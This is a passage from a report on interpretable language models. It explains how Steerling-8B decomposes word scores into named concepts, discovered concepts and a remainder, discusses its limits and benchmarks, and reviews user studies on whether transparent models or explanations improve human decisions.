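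2. Atlas groups the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning and discards the incoherent ones. Mistral Small names the rest, and Atlas merges near-duplicates. With some short lists for tone and other attributes, this gives 33,732 concepts.
3. A smaller model learns to assign these concepts to passages and labels the whole training corpus of more than a trillion tokens.

The labels are fairly rough. On passages held back from training, Mistral Small gave the assigned concepts an average relevance score of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means that a concept is moderately present.

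Guide Labs tested the names on people in two rounds. In the first, nine annotators saw a list of words that were unusually common in the passages for each of 100 concepts and made up a name for each list. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and called the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. In the second, eight annotators rated several names for each of 34 concepts without knowing where the names came from. On average, Atlas's names scored 3.98 out of 5, other annotators' names scored 3.50, and the names of similar but wrong concepts scored 2.72 or less.

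In this small sample, Atlas named groups of words about as well as people did. But the study compared the names with labelled text, not with what the concepts do inside the trained model. To check that, Guide Labs showed Mistral Small the words that each concept makes most likely in Steerling-8B, and it rated their match with the concept's name at 3.77 out of 5. Mistral Small had also written the tags and the names, so it was not a fully independent judge, although human raters gave slightly higher ratings than it did when both rated a sample of passages.

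The labels also don't show which words in a passage express a concept. Steerling-8B gives each token t its own probability kₜ for the concept, and training compares the label with the probability that the concept occurs at least once,

1 − Π(1 − kₜ).

For three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, this is 1 − (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.71. If the passage has the label, training pushes that figure towards 1.

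### The score for one word

An ordinary language model turns the text into a list of numbers, h. To score a possible next word y, it multiplies h by the word's own list, W_y, number by number, and adds up the results. Steerling-8B does the same but first splits h into three parts:

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε.

Kᵢ is a list of numbers that represents named concept i, and kᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how active that concept is. Uⱼ and uⱼ play the same roles for the 101,196 discovered concepts, which the model develops in training without labels. ε is the remainder that the concepts don't account for. For each token, the finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts.

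Each real list contains 4,096 numbers, but this example uses lists of two. The text is "The doctor prescribed", and the lists are (2, 1) for "insulin" and (1, 1.5) for "aspirin". The named concept "diabetes care" has the list (2, 1) and an activation of 0.9, so it contributes 0.9 × (2 × 2 + 1 × 1) = 4.5 to the score for "insulin". The other lists are (1, 0) for "clinical tone", (0, 2) for a discovered concept and (0.3, 0.3) for the remainder.

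| | Activation | "insulin" | "aspirin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes care | 0.9 | 4.50 | 3.15 |
| Clinical tone | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Discovered concept | 0.8 | 1.60 | 2.40 |
| Remainder | – | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Total | | 8.00 | 6.80 |

The model gives "insulin" a higher score than "aspirin". If a user sets "diabetes care" to 0 and changes nothing else, "insulin" falls to 3.50 and "aspirin" to 3.65, which puts "aspirin" ahead. The user can calculate this result exactly from the table, which a SHAP or LIME explanation of an ordinary network can't guarantee.

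The choice of word depends only on the differences between the words' scores, so the largest contribution isn't always the most important. "Diabetes care" adds 4.5 to the score for "insulin" but also 3.15 to the score for "aspirin", so it favours "insulin" by only 1.35. A concept that added 5 to every word's score would make the largest contribution but have no effect on the choice.

### How much goes through the remainder

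Whatever the concepts are, the three parts always add up to the same h that the model would have used without splitting it. If Guide Labs replaced the list for "diabetes care" with random numbers, the remainder would change to make up the difference, and "insulin" would still score 8. The explanation is therefore informative only if the remainder is small and the names are accurate.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier design with no remainder, in which every prediction had to pass through the concepts, and reported that such models performed almost as well as ordinary ones. But when Madsen and colleagues later removed the remainder from a test model with about 1.5 billion parameters, its performance dropped sharply. Its score fell from 36% to about 31% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense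 on which guessing scores 25%. Guide Labs kept the remainder in Steerling-8B and randomly switched it off during training so that the model would rely on it less.

On average, the remainder accounts for 12.4% of a score in the base model and 10.7% in the version trained to follow instructions. These shares are based on the absolute sizes of the three parts.

The other 87.6% in the base model includes discovered concepts, which have no labels, as well as named ones. A small remainder therefore doesn't mean that most of the explanation is labelled. In the example, the named concepts contribute 5.5 of the 8 points for "insulin", the discovered concept 1.6 and the remainder 0.9, or about 11%. If the contributions of the named and discovered concepts were swapped, the remainder would still be about 11%, but most of the score would come from a concept without a label.

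*Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' announcement of the model's release in February, reports that removing the remainder after training had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that the concepts together carry most of the information the model needs, but this result also doesn't separate the named concepts from the discovered ones.

### What remains opaque

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its explanations meet five conditions. The quantities in the explanation must take part in computing the output, and the explanation must predict what happens when someone changes them. Training must have prepared the model for such changes. The quantities' names must be accurate, and the named quantities must account for enough of the output. They state that meeting these conditions doesn't make the whole model understandable.

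Only the last step of Steerling-8B is white-box. A 32-layer transformer computes h, and small additional networks use h to compute how active each concept is, but these parts are as opaque as in any other language model. The concept module contains about 4% of the parameters. In the example, a reader can see that "diabetes care" added 4.5 points to "insulin", but not why the concept's activation was 0.9. The activation may have come from a blood sugar reading earlier in the text, or from the word "sugar" in a recipe. Deep Arguing has the same limitation, since its argument graph is exact only after a neural network has set the scores.

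Leakage is also still possible, meaning that an activation may carry more information than its concept's name suggests. Early in training, Guide Labs often gave the last step the correct labels in place of the model's own activations, but it had to phase this out because there are no labels when people use the model. In a test model that switched entirely to its own activations during the main training run, the match between concepts and words stalled at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 in one that kept using labels half the time. Steerling-8B made the full switch only in a later phase, and its match stayed at about 3.8. However, none of the four interpretability measures in the technical report directly tests for leakage.

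One of those measures, which tracks how strongly the named and discovered parts are correlated, worsened from 1.55 to 2.86 after Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions. The more these parts overlap, the less clear it is that information under a named concept is missing from the unlabelled ones.

Steerling-8B can also trace an output to the words in the prompt and to training data, but these explanations aren't exact sums. For the prompt, it uses Integrated Gradients, one of the methods that Bilodeau and colleagues proved are not guaranteed to do better than guessing. Integrated Gradients compares each word with a blank, and most language models aren't trained on blanks. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in hidden words, so it has learned to treat a blank as missing information. This makes the comparison more meaningful, but the theorem still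 applies.

A search tool finds the passages most similar to the output among about 11 billion in the training data. A person could use these passages to look for a likely source, but Madsen and colleagues don't claim that they caused the output. Removing them from the training data might not change what the model writes.

### Changing the concepts

If the concepts drive the output, people should be able to control the model by changing them. Guide Labs tested this by adding the list of numbers representing a concept to the model's internal state as it generated text. After the main training run, this had no effect for about a third of the concepts, at any strength the researchers tried. Guide Labs then trained the model specifically to respond to these changes. The initial failures suggest that an exact breakdown of the scores doesn't by itself give people reliable control over the text.

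After the extra training, the altered text scored 1.25 out of 2 for expressing the intended concept and 1.06 for quality, with Mistral Small as the judge. Describing the concept in the prompt had scored 0.91 and 1.59 on the earlier version of the model. Changing the concepts therefore had a stronger effect than prompting but produced worse writing.

Basu and colleagues, who don't work for Guide Labs, tested whether automatically changing Steerling-8B's concepts could correct its dangerous mistakes on their medical messages. The model had missed 85 of the 132 invented urgent cases. For each case, the researchers changed the 20 concepts most associated with recognising that type of emergency. The best of five settings, which switched those concepts off, corrected 17 of the missed cases but made the model miss 25 of the 47 it had caught. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 and caused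 29 new misses. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the chosen concepts worked no better than random ones.

This was a hard test because the model could barely do the task to begin with. It flagged 35% of the urgent cases but also 30% of the harmless messages. Guide Labs had then released only the base version, without instruction training. Correcting a few concepts can't help much if the model can't use them to do the task.

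Basu and colleagues also argue that the concepts hardly contribute to the model's computation, because 99.92% of the activations were below 0.01. That figure is weak evidence. A short passage is about only a few things, and the model is designed to use at most 32 of its 33,732 named concepts per token, which leaves at least 99.9% of them unused.

### Benchmarks and the cost of the concepts

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens, which took 320 GPUs about 21 days, and then on another 150 billion tokens with more mathematics and code. The models in the table are similar in size, and their base versions used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The two columns average different sets of benchmarks, so they can't be compared.

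| Model | Base version | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues say that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of its peers on average. That is roughly right for the base version, whose six peers average 57.8, but it beats only the two weakest of them and scores almost 16 points below OLMo 2. The instruction version scores about 26% below the average of its five peers.

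These comparisons don't show how much the concepts reduce accuracy, because the models also differ in their data, design and the amount of computing used to train them. Guide Labs tested that separately by training smaller models with and without the concept module, using from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Madsen and colleagues found that the module reduced accuracy by a small amount that stayed the same at every scale. One reason is that the list of concepts stays the same size. The module makes up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters, and they estimate that it would be under 1% of the largest models'.

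Training Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times the most computation used in those tests. Extrapolating from the smaller models gave a predicted loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of 2.61. The actual loss was 2.72, so the trend held fairly well. But this comparison tests the trend only for models with concepts. Measuring how much the module reduces performance at full size would require training the same 8-billion-parameter model without it. The finding that the reduction is small also applies only to the design with a remainder.

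### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI has tried to simplify the part that Steerling-8B leaves opaque. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained so that most of their weights are zero. Each neuron has only a few connections, so researchers can more easily find the circuit, the small part of the network that performs a particular task.

For a set of simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss. Deleting each circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on its task. This is better evidence than a probe provides, because it tests whether the model uses the circuit. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be explained one at a time,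 far more than in ordinary models.

The circuits are unlabeled, so researchers still have to work out what each one does. Sparse models also need a lot of compute. A network with few connections can do less than an ordinary network of the same size, so it has to be much larger to reach the same loss. Today's chips save little time by skipping scattered zero weights.

OpenAI's researchers also trained sparse models with "bridges", which translate between a sparse model's internal numbers and those of an existing ordinary model. Researchers might then study the sparse model to learn about the ordinary one. But the sparse model would be a surrogate, so they would need to check that both models compute their outputs in the same way.

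Models built with either approach are far less capable than the strongest models of late 2026, which often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The base version of Steerling-8B solved 8.5% of the short programming exercises in the HumanEval benchmark. The follow-up on sparse weights studied a model for code and another trained on simple stories. As of August 2026, Steerling-8B was still the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable, according to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026).

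## Experiments on whether people use transparent models better

An exact account of a model, such as a rule list or the breakdown of a word's score in Steerling-8B, helps only if people can use it. Researchers have tested this by showing some participants how a model works, or an explanation of its output, and showing others only the output. The benefits have usually been smaller than supporters of either approach expected.

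### Trust, understanding, reliance and decisions

These experiments measure four different outcomes, which people often treat as one:

- Trust is a belief that the system will help, usually measured with a questionnaire.
- Understanding is knowing how the system behaves. Researchers can test it by asking people to predict the system's output.
- Correct reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.
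- Better decisions are decisions that turn out to be right more often.

An explanation can make people more likely to follow a system's right advice but less likely to reject its wrong advice. Suppose that people follow 85% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice without explanations, and that persuasive explanations raise these figures to 95% and 85%.

| | Advice right in 80 cases | Advice right in 60 cases |
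|---|---|---|
| Right decisions without explanations | 68 + 8 = 76 | 51 + 16 = 67 |
| Right decisions with explanations | 76 + 3 = 79 | 57 + 6 = 63 |
| Mistakes caught without explanations | 8 of 20 | 16 of 40 |
| Mistakes caught with explanations | 3 of 20 | 6 of 40 |

In both columns, people catch fewer mistakes but also reject less of the good advice. Their decisions improve in the first column, where the system is more accurate, because the good advice they accept outweighs the mistakes they miss. If a study reported only accuracy, the explanations would appear to succeed in the first column and fail in the second, although people responded to them in the same way.

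### Guessing apartment prices

The best-known experiments on showing people a white-box model come from Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear model. One version of the model was

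price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The other version kept these three numbers and added weights for six more features, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. Both versions explained 82% of the variation in prices. After rounding, they gave the same prediction for all but one of the test apartments.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people were randomly divided into five groups. Two groups saw the two-feature model and two saw the eight-feature model, in each case one with the model's weights and one without. The fifth group had no model. Everybody saw all eight facts about each apartment. They practised on ten apartments, learning the real price each time, and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own price estimate.

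Seeing the weights helped people understand the model only if it was small. People who saw the two-feature formula were much better than the other groups at guessing the model's predictions, by nearly 0.9 standard deviations according to the published test statistics. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than the other three groups, including the people who saw no formula.

On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to follow it more closely. But people who saw the two-feature formula followed their model no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. The experiment was designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000. Those who saw the formula did say they were slightly more confident in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but this difference didn't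 reappear in the second experiment.

The last two apartments tested whether people noticed mistakes. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the two-feature model priced at

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000.

The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, even if there is only one bedroom. People who saw the weights had the reason for the mistake on the screen, yet their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who saw only the prediction. The published analysis implies a difference of about $37,000.

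The gap is modest, but it appeared in three of the four experiments. The table converts the published test statistics for this apartment into standard deviations. A positive number means people who saw the weights corrected the model less.

| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | 0.01 |
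| 4, no warning | 397 | Two-feature model only, no guessing of its output | 0.37 |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | 0.00 |

Results for the other unusual apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, were less consistent. In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights made larger errors about its price, but they didn't stay significantly closer to the model's prediction.

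These results cast some doubt on Rudin's argument that judges need to know how a score is calculated to combine it with facts it leaves out. Participants with the two-feature model were in a similar position, since they knew how many bedrooms each apartment had and the model ignored this. Half of them could see the model's formula, but seeing it didn't help them adjust for the number of bedrooms.

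### Why people missed the mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes. People looking at a display full of numbers might not notice that an apartment was odd. They might also have been influenced by their own earlier guess of the model's output, which was higher if they knew the formula. The fourth experiment dropped the guess, and the gap remained. It disappeared when people saw a message saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. This supports the first explanation, although the guesses may still have had some influence in the earlier experiments.

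The warning helped people in both groups, but someone has to identify the cases that need one. The researchers suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases, asking people for their own estimate first, or hiding the model's workings until someone asks to see them. The third experiment gives some support to the second idea, since people who had already estimated the price without the model were no worse at correcting the model when they could see its weights.

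The experiments used one kind of model and one task, and the participants were not property experts. Some participants may have thought the two-feature model crude because they could see six facts that it ignored. The eight-feature model gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms to offset its weight for bedrooms, which could easily look like an error. A better-designed display might have produced better results, but developers can't assume that their own displays will do so.

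### Explanations added to an AI's advice

Many more experiments have tested post hoc explanations. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of tasks in which people choose between categories. People who received AI advice with an explanation did better than people with no help, by 0.52 standard deviations. Most of that benefit came from the advice. In a comparison of 7,706 participants, those who received advice with explanations did only 0.09 standard deviations better than those who received the advice alone. If the standard deviation were 15 percentage points, that would be about 1.4 points.

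Even this estimate may be too high. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the benefit was 0.05 and not statistically significant, while in those with the highest risk it was 0.28. The benefit was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could be due to chance. Most of the studies used post hoc methods, so Haag couldn't determine whether white-box models help people more.

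Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, analysed 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. More trust is good only if the system deserves it. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 people, in which explanations made participants more likely to accept an AI's decisions even when the decisions were wrong.

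Some studies are more encouraging. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology*, lay people's final judgements about radiology reports were more often correct when the AI's advice came with an explanation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. In one of these, which deliberately mixed right and wrong recommendations, explanations made clinicians better at telling them apart. But in three of the 11, clinicians sometimes relied on the system too much or favoured advice that confirmed their own views, especially when they found the explanations very reassuring or were short of time.

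The results may be mixed partly because participants rarely learn whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with an AI against whichever of the two did better alone. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases. When people received explanations but no feedback on the right answers, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they received both, it did about 0.3 standard deviations better, but that estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no benefit.

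This result doesn't contradict Haag's, because an explanation can slightly improve how people use an AI's advice and still leave them less accurate than the AI alone. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any feedback, and none assigned it at random, so those 10 may have had better results for other reasons.

Participants in the apartment experiments got feedback during practice but not during the test. None of the practice apartments had three bathrooms, so participants had no chance to learn that the model made mistakes on apartments that did.

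### Police officers and their own judgement

Professionals can compare the advice with their own experience. In *‘Just like I thought’*, 124 Dutch police officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose between two places to intercept the suspects. A mock AI system recommended one of them. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation matched what officers would normally expect and whether it came with an explanation, such as that robbers often escape by the motorway. The officers completed 294 scenarios in total.

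Their average trust in the recommendation, on a scale from 1 to 7, was:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice against usual judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice matching usual judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Matching advice raised trust by about 0.38 points after adjusting for repeated answers from the same officer. Explanations raised it by about 0.13, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −0.13 to 0.40, so the experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it.

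Ignoring advice that contradicts years of experience may be a sensible way to treat an unfamiliar system, but an officer who does so could be correcting a mistake or repeating a prejudice. The scenarios had no known right answer, so the experiment measured trust and behaviour but couldn't show whether either was appropriate. The explanations were also short and gave reasons most officers would already know, so they were unlikely to change anyone's mind.

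Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tried to measure whether trust was appropriate. They asked 12 retired Dutch officers and 180 lay people to choose areas for police patrols over eight rounds. A simulated assistant, whose advice was right in half of the rounds, gave either no explanation or one in text, pictures or both. The officers' trust averaged 61 on a scale from −100 to 100 with the combined format, compared with 41 for the other formats. This is weak evidence because there were only about three officers per format.

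No explanation format made either group better at distinguishing good advice from bad. The officers chose the right area in about four rounds out of eight and the lay people in about three. Lay people rated the pictures and the combined format as more useful than no explanation, although neither improved their choices. However, the researchers had decided which areas counted as right, because nobody can establish the best place for a patrol. Participants may therefore have failed some rounds because they had no good way to work out the right answer.

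### Arguments written for doctors

Would people do better with explanations in the form of arguments? Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, asked eight doctors from two German hospitals to assess ten real patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The possible diagnoses were an epileptic seizure, fainting and a psychogenic seizure, which resembles an epileptic one but has a psychological cause. After making their own diagnosis, the doctors rated three kinds of argument for the right one:

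- The first named two features of the case that supported the diagnosis.
- The second described changes to the case that would have led to each of the other diagnoses.
- The third gave reasons for ruling the other diagnoses out.

The doctors found the first kind the easiest to understand and the most plausible. They gave all three rather low marks for completeness, and most said they wouldn't use similar arguments to explain a case to a colleague. In interviews, they said they didn't know how reliable the explanations or the predictions were. They also disliked getting the same types of argument for every patient, however simple or ambiguous the case. Their own explanations often ruled out other diagnoses, yet they gave low ratings to the arguments that did this.

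The study didn't measure whether the arguments improved diagnosis. The doctors weren't asked to reconsider after reading them, and there was no group without arguments. There was also little room for improvement, since all eight doctors had already agreed on the correct diagnosis in eight of the ten cases.

This also isn't strong evidence about formal argumentation, because the researchers only filled sentence templates with the outputs of LIME and a counterfactual method. The Dutch police's tool, by contrast, computes its advice from arguments that attack one another. The underlying model here was a Bayesian network with 36 features, which Liedeker and colleagues class as white-box, but the doctors saw only post hoc explanations of it.

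Those explanations weren't entirely faithful either. If one of LIME's top two features wasn't on a list of features that medical experts considered relevant, the researchers replaced it with a less important feature that was. This probably made the arguments more convincing to doctors, but it also hid any case in which the model relied on something medically irrelevant, which is what a doctor checking the model for errors would most want to see.

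### Why faithfulness doesn't guarantee any of the four

Even with a faithful explanation, all four outcomes depend on what people notice, what they already know and how much time they have.

The eight-feature apartment formula was perfectly faithful, but people who saw it were worse at predicting its output. For ordinary apartments in the first two experiments, their own estimates were further from the model's good predictions and less accurate than those of the other groups with a model. A faithful explanation can also lower trust by revealing a bad reason for a prediction. If doctors learned that a model lowers its risk estimate for patients with asthma, they should trust it less.

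Someone who fully understands a model may still miss its mistakes. She can work out that the two-feature model will price an apartment at $1,516,000 without realising that this is too much. To see that, she has to notice the missing bedrooms and know something about what buyers want, and the formula includes neither bedrooms nor buyers' preferences.

An unfaithful explanation can raise trust because people usually judge it by whether it sounds reasonable, and they can't compare it with the model. In the police experiments, the researchers wrote the explanations for simulated systems, so the explanations didn't describe any real computation. The experiments on the fraud intake tool also used a mock system, and explanations still increased citizens' trust.

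### What experts might gain from auditing a model

Supporters of white-box models can reply that these experiments test the wrong use. Most participants spent less than two hours with a simple or simulated system, and many knew little about the subject. A hospital or bank might have experts examine a readable model for months before anyone relied on it. Berger and colleagues give this reply some support, because they found that researchers have mostly studied people under conditions that make learning difficult.

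Auditing a model also differs from using its advice. A user has to notice the one odd case among many ordinary ones, often in a hurry. An auditor can ignore the individual cases, read the weights and look for inputs that would produce absurd results. If she finds that the model overvalues bathrooms, the developers can correct it once for everybody.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the unusual apartments by looking at their model's weights and seeing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They say that finding such cases in a black box would have required more detailed analysis. The researchers could predict the mistake from the same formula that did not help participants notice it. The pneumonia project is a more realistic example of finding a problem this way, since researchers saw the asthma pattern in a readable model before anyone used the neural networks on patients.

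Neither example included a comparison group. The two examples show that experts can find serious errors by reading a model, but not how many errors experts miss, how often they object to something correct, or whether they would have found the same errors by testing a black box. None of the experiments described here gave experts months to audit a model. To measure the benefit, researchers could plant errors in a model, give some teams its full workings and others a black box with post hoc tools and unlimited queries, and then count the errors each team found, the false alarms and the hours spent.
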